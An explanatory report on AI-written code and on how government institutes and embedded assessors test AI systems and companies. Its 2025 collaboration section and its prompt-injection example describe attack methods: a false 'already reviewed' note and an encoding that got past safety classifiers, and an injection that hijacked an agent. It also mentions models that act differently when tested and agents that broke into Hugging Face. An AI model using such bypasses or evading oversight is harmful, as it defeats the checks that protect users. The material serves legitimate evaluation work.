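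A rising count of reported vulnerabilities may also mean that people are searching harder, because the count includes old faults that AI has just found as well as new ones it has written. In June 2026, 21 organisations reported about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record, according to The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*. The surge began in April, when Anthropic announced a model that is good at finding vulnerabilities. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) relays a forecast by FIRST, an association of security response teams, which also attributes the growth to AI-assisted discovery and to changes in reporting.

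Two studies that compare agents with people find no sign that agents introduce more bugs. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bug fixes back to their causes and found a lower share of bug-introducing changes in agents' pull requests, though most of the differences were not statistically significant. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, looked at which change came immediately before a bug fix in the same file. Claude Code's changes came just before a fix about a third as often as chance would predict from its share of the project's changes.

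However, that result counts only fixes by people, so it misses the agent's mistakes when a developer asks the agent to repair them. This could matter a good deal, because 55% of Claude Code's changes looked like bug fixes, compared with 42% of people's changes in the same projects.

Both studies also depend on knowing which changes an AI wrote. Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 changes by Claude Code, but the usual method, searching for its account, would have found only 28,154 (3.3%). Cursor, another popular tool, left its settings files in 28,909 projects but no signature on any change. OpenAI's Codex mostly submits its work through pull requests, and merging them erases the agent's name. The comparison group of "human" code therefore contains an unknown amount of AI code, and some signed changes are mostly a person's work. Companies have the same difficulty internally. In a survey by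 JetBrains, which sells developer tools, teams using AI named tracking its changes as a concern, according to Help Net Security's *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (2026).

Figures on production incidents come mostly from vendors. Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), by a company that sells tools for measuring engineering work, draws on records from 22,000 developers. It compared each team's quarters of lowest and highest AI use and found that incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%. Faros' *The AI code quality mirage* (2026) reports that the rise was only 14.5% in a later edition covering the most recent 12 months. Monthly incidents still rose by 125.4%, so customers met more failures even though each change was only slightly riskier. Faros takes the smaller rise per pull request as a sign that teams have adapted, but the drop may also mean that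 the result depends heavily on the period and teams studied. Neither edition had a comparison group that didn't adopt AI. Merges without review rose by 76.3%, but that could mean a rise from 5% to 9% of all merges or from 40% to 71%.

New Relic, which sells software for monitoring live systems, commissioned Hanover Research to survey 200 US technology managers in 2026. In the previous six months, 82% had experienced at least one production failure they linked to AI-written code, and 78% reported more incidents over the past year. Yet 94% rated AI code as better than human code at the time of review. These figures are based on managers' impressions rather than incident records, and the survey doesn't give a matching figure for failures in human-written code. At companies where AI writes most of the code, most failures would involve AI code even if it were no worse than human code.

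Laboratory tests assess AI-written code before anyone reviews it. Veracode, which sells code-scanning tools, found in October 2026 that 38% of AI-written samples failed its security tests, down from 44%, according to TechRadar's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*. The best two models still had a 27% failure rate.

A company can answer much of this for its own code by giving agents their own accounts, keeping their signatures through the merge, and recording the code's author in its table of escaped defects. It should compare agents with people only within the same risk tier, because teams may give agents the easier work. The Georgia Tech tracker can't do this for closed-source products because it works from public fixes.

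## Why government teams outside the company find this hard

A company can plant faults in its own code and re-read its own approvals because it has the code and the record of every change. Government teams that have to judge the same software usually have neither, and how much they miss depends on what they have to find out.

### Two kinds of government team

Some government teams test AI companies' systems, often before release. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a recently renamed part of the Commerce Department. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar bodies in 10 other countries. Governments want these teams to find out what harm a system could help someone do, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a network, and whether its safeguards would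 prevent that. The institutes do not certify anything as safe. According to the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the science is too new for that, and a test gives a snapshot of one system's abilities and weaknesses.

These teams can normally use the model. They give it questions and tasks, sometimes in a version with weaker safeguards, and study its responses. CAISI had run more than 40 such evaluations by the time it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the British institute's researchers don't learn how the leading models are trained. The institute has no legal power to demand anything.

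Other government teams buy or regulate software. Suppose a benefits agency pays a vendor for a website where people claim housing support. The agency has to establish that the site pays the right amounts, keeps each claim private and could keep running if the vendor went bankrupt. It typically gets a login, a manual, written answers about the vendor's security practices and perhaps a summary of a security test. A regulator gets documents. For software in medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration's 2023 guidance asks for the design, a risk analysis, test results and a list of known, unfixed faults, but not the source code.

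A regulator that can only run a product may see different behaviour from what its users see. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and switched on the full pollution controls only then. The cars passed in the laboratory, and the discrepancy came to light after researchers measured their exhaust on the road. The AI institutes have the same worry, and the British one studies whether models detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

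### What insiders use and outsiders lack

| What insiders have | What they do with it | What an outside team normally has instead |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | See each change, and the request behind it, before it takes effect | Release notes, or a new version without any |
| The power to block a merge | Hold a change until somebody fixes the fault | A report that the company may act on |
| Tests that run on every change | Hear about a break within minutes | Their own tests, run whenever they have access |
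| Design discussions | Learn why a safeguard exists and what the team rejected | Finished documents, which usually leave out the rejected options |
| Records of past incidents | Look first where the product has failed before | Public notices, and whatever else the company chooses to share |
| The people who wrote or requested the code | Get an answer the same day | A contact person and a list of written questions |

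The invoice team's security engineer saw the complaint from A<B Consulting in a chat channel, knew which package produced the PDFs, and found the same fault in four other documents. An outside tester who ordered something under an ordinary name would have received a correct invoice.

Coding agents have reduced the value of the last row, because a developer who prompts an agent may be unable to explain the code it writes. The developer's instructions to the agent and any saved record of its session are also inside the company, so the outside team has lost a source of explanations without gaining another.

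*Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, reports that public commenters named lack of access as one of the chief barriers to holding AI companies accountable. It lists documentation, data, code and models among the things evaluators may need, often with the software needed to run a model in its usual setting. Even with all of these, an outside team would have no say in the company's new pull requests.

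### How an outside test goes stale

Suppose an institute tests a coding agent for prompt injection in March. The institute hides a line in an issue telling the agent to send a customer file to an outside address, then runs the agent 100 times. It counts an attack as successful if the agent's computer contacts that address, which happens 30 times. The company adds a filter, and in April the count is 4.

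In June the company changes the product so that the coding agent passes all its web requests to a second agent on another machine. The change is one pull request among thousands, and nobody thinks to tell the institute. When the institute repeats its test in July, the count is 0, because the coding agent's computer no longer contacts any address. The second agent sends the file in 12 of the 100 runs. If the filter doesn't cover that agent, the institute will record an improvement from 4 to 0, although the real rate has tripled.

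If the test had been in the main repository, the developer who moved the web requests would probably have come across it. Without seeing any code, the institute's tester can still openly ask the agent to fetch a harmless page from the same address before each run. In July the test would not have recorded that request, which would have shown that it was monitoring the wrong machine. Keeping access to the March version would also help. If the attack still succeeded about 30 times there, the tester would know that the product had changed and the test had not. But companies retire old versions, and an outside team can't keep one running on its own.

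### The barriers, one at a time

Trade secret law gives companies a reason to be cautious about sharing information, apart from any wish to hide faults. In the US, information counts as a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company can lose legal protection by sharing it carelessly. Government testers therefore sign confidentiality agreements, which limit what they can publish. Contracts with other parties also limit what a company can share. The benefits website may include a component licensed from another firm, whose source code the vendor has no right to pass on, and the vendor's incident records may name other customers.

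Sharing source code also creates more places to steal it from. If each organisation that holds a copy independently has a 2% chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak among six holders is about 11%. Government systems are not obviously safer than a company's. A cyberattack in November 2026 forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline, and the prime minister said AI tools had enabled it, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. A list of vulnerabilities that the company knows about and hasn't fixed may be more dangerous to share than the code, because it would save an attacker much more work.

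Anything a government holds may also fall under disclosure law. The US Freedom of Information Act lets anybody request an agency's records, but it exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and agencies generally have to warn a company before they release its material. In the UK, the exemption for commercial interests does not apply if the public interest in disclosure is greater, but a separate exemption covers information given in confidence. Source code is therefore unlikely to be released. An institute's own written assessment is a harder case because it mixes the company's secrets with the government's judgement, and lawyers may have to review it line by line.

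One government team often examines several competing companies. If a tester learns from company A's design documents that its filter can't read text in a certain cipher, she would naturally try the same cipher on company B, and could reveal something about A's design by explaining why. To reduce this risk, the AI Security Institute divides its staff into groups with named members who see only what they need, and it uses code names for each company and each pre-release test. But a group that sees only one company can't notice that two companies have made the same mistake.

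Testing windows before a release are short. Outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The institute's early plan had three tiers of testing. The lightest is automated and takes one to two weeks, including checks and a report. A concerning result leads to a second tier of another one to two weeks, and perhaps a third that lasts several more. A team with only one week might not find a reason for deeper tests until its access ends. The institute therefore writes its tests, and even drafts its reports, before it receives a model.

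Longer windows have a different problem, because the product keeps changing. At Anthropic's rate of roughly 30,000 changes a day, there would be about 600,000 changes while a version was frozen for 20 working days, though most would be unrelated to the system under test. The institute has considered testing an earlier "proxy" model that resembles the final one, but it says that how to define and check the resemblance is an open question.

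Every arrangement also uses staff time on both sides. If three of a company's engineers each spend ten hours a week for 14 weeks helping one institute, that comes to 420 hours. For eleven institutes, the total is 4,620 hours, or a year's full-time work for between two and three people. A large AI company can easily spare that. The benefits agency's vendor might have 20 employees, and for a company that size, giving up that much staff time is a serious objection even if it has nothing to hide.

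### Software that an agency has paid for

An agency that pays for software doesn't automatically get the source code, or the right to show it to anyone. In US defence contracts, for example, the government's rights to custom software usually depend on who paid to develop it. If the government paid for all the development, it normally gets unlimited rights. If the vendor paid for all of it, the government may use the software but, with some exceptions, may not pass the source code to another company. If both paid, the government may share the code only for government purposes, normally for five years, and then gets unlimited rights. For ordinary commercial software, the government gets much the same licence as other customers.

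An agency can have unlimited rights in source code that it has never received, because the contract did not require the vendor to deliver it.

On the benefits website, the vendor may have built the login and the storage of claims at its own expense, while the agency paid only for the housing support rules. The agency would have broad rights in the rules, but the code that stops one claimant from reading another's file would probably be in the vendor's part. The agency might need the vendor's consent to hire a security company to read that part. If the site runs on the vendor's own servers, the agency has no copy of the program and may not know when it changes.

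Auditors have found the same difficulty with weapons. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, identified seven Army and Air Force programmes, including the C-17 transport aircraft and the Stryker armoured vehicle, in which the services lacked rights to technical data and had to change their plans for maintaining equipment, finding new suppliers or inviting competing bids for parts. GAO traced the problem mainly to decisions made when the services first bought the systems. When the Air Force later tried to arrange C-17 maintenance at its own depots, some suppliers refused to provide the data.

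That finding is 20 years old and concerns technical data, such as drawings and repair instructions, which US defence rules treat separately from software. But the problem persisted in 2023, when GAO listed a lack of technical data among the obstacles to maintaining the F-35 fighter. An agency is in the strongest position to ask for source code before it signs a contract, when it knows least about what it will need.

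### What Anthropic and OpenAI shared in 2025

Both companies published accounts of their work with the two institutes on 12 September 2025. These accounts are the best public evidence of what outsiders can do with unusual access, but each company chose what to report.

According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave the institutes early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that detect attempts to get dangerous help from a model. The institutes could test the model in several configurations, from unprotected to fully protected, which let them develop an attack on an easy version and then adapt it to harder ones. Anthropic also shared the design of its safeguards, a record of known vulnerabilities and the classifiers' scores. A tester who learns only that a request was blocked can't tell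 whether it came closer to getting through than the last one, but a fall in the score from 0.97 to 0.71 would show that it did.

The testers got past the early filters by adding a note that falsely claimed a human had already reviewed the content. They also found a universal jailbreak (a method that works for many harmful requests) that hid the exchange in an encoding the filters did not recognise. Anthropic patched the first weakness but restructured the safeguards after the second, because a patch would have stopped only that version of the attack.

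CAISI's work with OpenAI was closer to ordinary software security. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. Early access helped CAISI understand how the system was built before it attacked the released version. Its team first thought the two flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way, but then combined them with a prompt injection that took control of the agent. The full attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the agent's computer for that session and impersonate the user on websites they were logged in to. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

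The British institute worked on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The teams met about once a week, and the institute submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some described how harmful content could get in or out of the product without triggering any check, and OpenAI changed the product's configuration to prevent this.

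Because this work wasn't tied to one launch, it largely avoided the problem of the one-week window. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute received non-public tools and details of the safeguards. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that the companies also shared training data, but neither company's account mentions this.

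Regular meetings and design documents gave the testers part of what insiders get from colleagues and design discussions. Neither company describes giving them source code, pull requests or a test that ran on every change. The accounts also leave out how many attacks failed and how long most fixes took, so they don't show how much the extra access contributed. OpenAI notes that some flaws would have been much harder to find without that access. This supports giving testers deeper access, but it also means some of the flaws were less urgent than they sound.

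### How access, rigour and security trade off

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them and how long they have. It proposes three levels of access.

| Level | Use of the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask questions and read the answers and reasoning, with safeguards on or off | System prompt, safeguards and their performance, statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
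| 2 | Also train it further on their own data, and see the probabilities behind its answers | Also how the company ran its internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| 3 | Also inspect and change its internal workings | Also full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

The 20 days come from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which treats that as enough for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given evaluators longer. Their description of the first level is a little inconsistent, because it mentions minimal time but includes the full 20 days.

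Giving testers the probabilities at the second level makes testing more rigorous but less secure. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who can only ask questions needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, by the formula used earlier for sampling approvals. A tester who can see the probabilities of the model's words can estimate the rate for a particular short answer directly. But outsiders can also use those probabilities to work out facts about the model's size and design, which the company wants to keep from competitors.

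More of one kind of access doesn't always make up for less of another. A team with one week can make little use of a thousand pages of internal test results. Some weaknesses, such as a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, are very hard to find by asking the model questions, however much time the team has.

Charnock and colleagues conclude that companies can provide the second level of access today, because confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and controlled interfaces can probably contain the risks. This is plausible, but they rely mostly on safeguards from other industries and don't test them on AI companies. They also worked from public information, so companies may already provide more access than they found. None of the three levels includes the product's source code or its pull requests, so a tester with the highest level of access could still miss the June change in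 the prompt injection example.

### Is secrecy the main obstacle?

Secrecy matters, and the strongest evidence is what the institutes found in 2025 when companies relaxed it. But it is probably not the main obstacle, because there are good reasons to doubt that full access to the code would solve most of the problem.

One reason is a shortage of skilled people. The British institute has roughly 100 staff. If Anthropic gave it the whole repository, reading 30,000 changes a day at 20 minutes each would take 10,000 hours a day. Working eight hours a day on nothing else, its entire staff could read 8% of this one company's changes.

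The US centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That would cover 51 salaries of £145,000 (about $195,000), the most the British institute pays below senior leadership, and leave nothing for computing. In April 2026, the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned a few months later, and the centre still has no permanent head. It has also stopped publishing its research.

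In June a House committee advanced a bill to put the centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). OpenAI also wants a stronger centre to lead the testing of the most advanced systems, and argues for a single national regime in place of separate state laws (*Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). Britain is adding £120 million to its institute's funding.

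Money doesn't explain everything. CAISI found the ChatGPT Agent flaws on a small budget, with people who understood both ordinary software security and AI. The centre's silence since the summer may be due more to politics than to a lack of staff.

Missing context is a better alternative explanation to secrecy, because full access to the code wouldn't supply it. Critical flaws can go unnoticed even in open-source software, which any government can read. Governments and companies shut down websites on 22 October 2026 after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. PHP's source code has been public since the 1990s. Cloudflare's specialists also had all the code of their OAuth library and still overlooked the missing check. An outside team with a copy of the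 shop's repository would be worse placed than those specialists, because it would see what the code does without knowing what the accountants wanted.

The third rival explanation is the loss of independence, which results partly from overcoming secrecy. The 2025 work succeeded because the testers attacked prototypes, the companies changed them and the testers attacked again. OpenAI reports that, by the end, the British institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger. That is probably true, but the institute had helped to strengthen them. An embedded security engineer who helped design the refund page shouldn't approve it, and the same reasoning applies here. This kind of help wasn't limited to one project. When NIST announced the first US agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, it already planned to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

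Government teams can depend on the companies in other ways. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the technology trade association techUK, reports that a new British government laboratory for AI and biosecurity will get up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies give the AI Security Institute access voluntarily, so a harsh public report could make the next model harder to obtain. No public evidence shows that this has softened a finding, but the institute keeps much of its research private, so outsiders couldn't easily tell. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, sold his Anthropic shares after he joined, which removes a personal conflict of interest but not the institute's reliance on the company.

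Governments can also compromise a tester's independence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the US centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings, while others think the centre might gain influence and money. Governments can also withhold access. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until a US review. Britain has since announced that its institute is testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If the reports are right, the obstacle was another government's decision, which even a company willing to share everything could not have removed.

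Secrecy is probably still the first obstacle for the benefits agency, because it can't hire anybody to review the source code without rights to it. Secrecy matters less for the two institutes than it did before 2025. They can already test models without safeguards and see some of the companies' internal documents, and they are now more often limited by time, staff and the difficulty of knowing what has changed since the last test. More access would still help them, particularly advance notice of changes like the one in June, but somebody must also have the time and knowledge to use each extra document.

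## Ways to give outside teams a closer view

The table compares five ways a company can give an outside assessor (a person or body it doesn't employ) a closer view of its software. Companies and governments often combine them.

| Arrangement | What the outsider sees | What the outsider can do | What the outsider can usually publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and signed statements | What the company chose to write down | Question the reasoning and ask for more | An opinion, without confidential details |
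| Tests handed to the company | Pass or fail for each version | Choose what to check, and hear early about a break | Results, if the agreement allows it |
| Supervised reading of source code | Selected files on one date | Trace a rule to the line that enforces it | Conclusions, but rarely any code |
| Assessors inside the company | Internal systems, records and some of the staff | Follow up what they find, within an agreed scope | Findings, after the company has removed confidential parts |
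| Legal powers | Whatever the law names | Demand an answer and punish a refusal | Little, because the law protects trade secrets |

### Documents and signed statements

A signed statement, or attestation, makes someone at the company accountable for a claim, such as that every change to payment code had a second reader. From 2024, US agencies had to collect a signed form about secure development from their software suppliers. In January 2026 the White House budget office let each agency decide whether to require the form. A false statement can have legal consequences, which gives the signer a reason to be accurate. But the agency still can't see any changes that skipped the second reader.

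A careful reader can find weaknesses in a company's argument without seeing its systems. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. For the August report, Anthropic also shared a private version and a large amount of internal data with METR. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

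One reviewer can also compare several companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies provided internal models and non-public information. METR wrote each company a private report, and each company approved what METR could disclose before the public report came out.

### Tests that the company runs for the outsider

An outside team can write a test and give it to the company, which adds it to the main repository and runs it in CI on every pull request. This would probably have kept the institute's prompt injection test from going stale, and the institute wouldn't have needed to see any code.

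NIST does something similar with cryptographic software. Its server sends out inputs, an accredited laboratory runs the product on them, and the server checks the answers. The laboratory doesn't have the right answers beforehand, and the validation covers only the version tested.

Suppose the benefits agency gives its vendor a test that signs in as one claimant and tries to open another's file. Each month the vendor reports that the test passed. The agency doesn't know whether a developer loosened the test, or whether it ran on the version that claimants use.

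The agency can answer both questions with a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash, and in practice nobody can make a different file with the same hash. The agency calculates the hash of its test before handing it over. For every release, the CI service records the hashes of the test and the finished program, the result and the date, and signs this record with a digital key that the vendor's developers can't use. SLSA's specification includes signed records of this kind, which show how a program was built and from what source.

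If the vendor supplies an app, the agency can calculate the hash of its own copy and compare it with the hash in the test record. If they match, the test ran on the version that shipped. If they differ, the vendor shipped something else, perhaps because it rebuilt the program after the test. A script can make the comparison in a second, so the agency can check every release.

The benefits website is harder to check because its program runs on the vendor's servers and the agency has no copy to compare. Some processors support remote attestation, which means they can sign a measurement of the software they have loaded, using a key the manufacturer built in. Few ordinary websites are set up for this. A simpler substitute is for the agency to run its test against the live site at random times. If the live site fails in a week when the signed records show only passes, the records don't describe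 the software claimants use.

A signature shows who signed a record, but not that the record is true. A dishonest vendor that controls its own CI service could make it sign a false result. Cheating is harder if another company runs the CI service, or if every record goes into a public log that nobody can quietly edit. Neither measure shows that the test works, so the agency should also ask the vendor to remove the ownership check in a private copy and run the test while both sides watch, to confirm that the test fails.

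Once a test is handed over, it can no longer serve as a held-out test. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), a paper on testing proprietary AI, describes this as half of a shared problem, in which the company wants to protect its model and the evaluators their tests. The paper explores cryptography and special hardware as solutions, but these are probably beyond a small agency. The agency can hand over its basic tests and keep a few others to run itself against the live site.

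### Reading source code under supervision

A company that won't hand over its code may let outsiders read it on the company's terms. Microsoft has let governments inspect Windows source code under controlled conditions since 2003. In US patent cases, each side's experts often read the other's code on a computer without a network connection and may print only a limited number of pages.

Reading code is slow, so the choice of files matters most. An outside specialist who reads 200 lines an hour for six hours a day covers 7,200 lines in six days, or 3.6% of a website with 200,000 lines. For the benefits website, the specialist should start from the rule that no claimant can see another's file and read every line that enforces it. A developer from the vendor should be in the room, because asking "what else can open this file?" may save a day of searching. The specialist should also pick some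 code files without warning, in case the vendor tidied the ones it expected to show.

The reading covers the code only as it was on one date. It also doesn't establish whether the vendor runs the code it showed, which even the best-resourced team to try this could not determine.

### The Huawei centre in Britain

British phone companies used equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, and the government worried that this equipment could give China a way into the country's networks. In 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, where about 40 people with British security clearance examined its products, including the source code. Huawei employed the staff and paid for the centre. From 2014 an oversight board chaired by a senior British cyber security official, with members from Huawei, published annual reports on the centre.

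Until 2017 the board concluded that the centre's work had sufficiently reduced the risks to national security. In each report from 2018 to 2021, it said it could give only limited assurance.

The main reason was that the phone companies installed finished programs, so the centre had to show that these were built from the source code its staff had read. The direct way is to build the program again from the same code and check that the two files are identical. But building the same code twice can produce slightly different files, for example because the build includes the date, which makes a harmless difference hard to tell from a planted one. Huawei's build process was so complicated that the centre couldn't reliably reproduce its products. In its 2019 report, the board also said it had limited confidence that Huawei itself understood what any given build contained.

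The code the centre could read was poor. One product for 4G networks contained 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a free encryption package, and 304 partial copies of 14 versions. Whenever researchers found a flaw in OpenSSL, Huawei would have to find and fix every affected copy. The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators in 2018, many of them basic, such as default passwords. The officials did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects.

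In July 2020 the government ordered phone companies to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, mainly because new US sanctions would force Huawei to change its supply of chips and officials doubted that they could assess the resulting products. Nearly ten years of reading code didn't settle whether the equipment was safe, but the board could not have discovered how unreliable the builds were without access to the code. Before an agency pays anyone to read code, it can ask the vendor to prove that its builds are reliable by building one release twice, on two separate machines, and showing that the files match.

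### Assessors inside the company

AI companies began placing outside assessors in their own offices in late 2026. The immediate cause was a July incident in which agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, both non-profits, investigated from inside OpenAI. According to Reuters, the work was planned for two days but took six, spread over three visits, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

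Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught this incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether AI systems secretly work against their developers, adds that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model, so it wants assessors to have the same access as employees. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both promised something close to this in September.

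Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to see the information and report their conclusions. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. The restriction on architecture probably covers some source code too, because code that builds a model has to specify its architecture.

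Only METR has this access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit research lab) and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. According to the announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors may receive saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and may talk with staff, depending on what each evaluation needs. But source code is not among the resources listed for Apollo's first stage or in Transluce's terms. All four are mainly studying models, and none has announced a review of how OpenAI checks changes to its products.

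| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would detect it | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception |
| The company's control over publication | No veto, but it can require narrowly defined redactions | It may request redactions of confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | It may request redactions, and bars all results on models used only internally |
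| What the assessor may say about the limits | It may dispute a redaction in public without revealing the content | It may explain how redactions affect its conclusions | It may say if restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its limits publicly as essential. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes an unusual rule about conversations from Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. Apollo can't publish anything based on what an OpenAI employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

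*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access and will publish which requests OpenAI granted or refused. It takes no payment, and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full findings, including those it can't publish.

For its first assessment, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to an outside check.

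#### The dispute over trade secrets

Companies worry that a report could reveal trade secrets, or that an assessor could take them to a competitor. Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had promised evaluators editorial independence in September but were still seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the assessors at work and barring an assessor from working at two companies at once. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

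Redactions can remove most of the evidence even when the assessor controls the conclusions. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster. He added that the assessment began before the embedded programme and is separate from it.

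His reason may be sound, since faster AI development is the risk that METR was assessing, but readers have to trust METR. Cotra (2026) had argued in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that the science of losing control of AI is too immature to rely on that kind of trust. She thinks the field can't develop safety standards if it relies on judgements whose evidence nobody else can examine. A redacted report is less of a problem for a narrow question, such as whether one claimant can read another's file, because the agency can run the test itself.

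#### What critics object to

OpenAI's arrangement drew the most criticism. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none has access to OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee who wants to report a problem quietly would probably stay silent. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

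Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, objects that OpenAI in many cases approves the individual researchers and sets different terms for each group. Some screening of staff who will see trade secrets is reasonable, as it was at the Huawei centre, but power over who may talk to them is harder to defend.

Anthropic compares its programme to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have whole teams of examiners and processes that have been examined for decades, while "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab".

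Bank examiners also work for the state, and a bank can't dismiss them, whereas AI companies choose their assessors and can decline to invite them again. METR and Redwood acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report on the Hugging Face attack. They stood by their findings and said that the edits OpenAI suggested removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

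All these assessors are private organisations. No government team has announced comparable access to an AI company. The British and US institutes received prototypes and design information in 2025, but neither company, in its account of that work, mentions giving government staff the kind of access to internal systems that METR had. The Huawei centre is the closest known precedent for a government-supervised team with routine access to a company's source code.

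### Making deep access safe

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) offers the most detailed proposals for limiting leaks. The paper, written for RUSI, a British defence and security institute, draws on three workshops and advice from 39 experts. It sorts the dangers into seven categories, including model theft, accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that continues after the work has ended, and rates how severe each one is for six kinds of access. It proposes technical, procedural and contractual safeguards and assigns each to the company, the assessor or both.

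The principles behind these safeguards also suit a reading of the benefits website's code:

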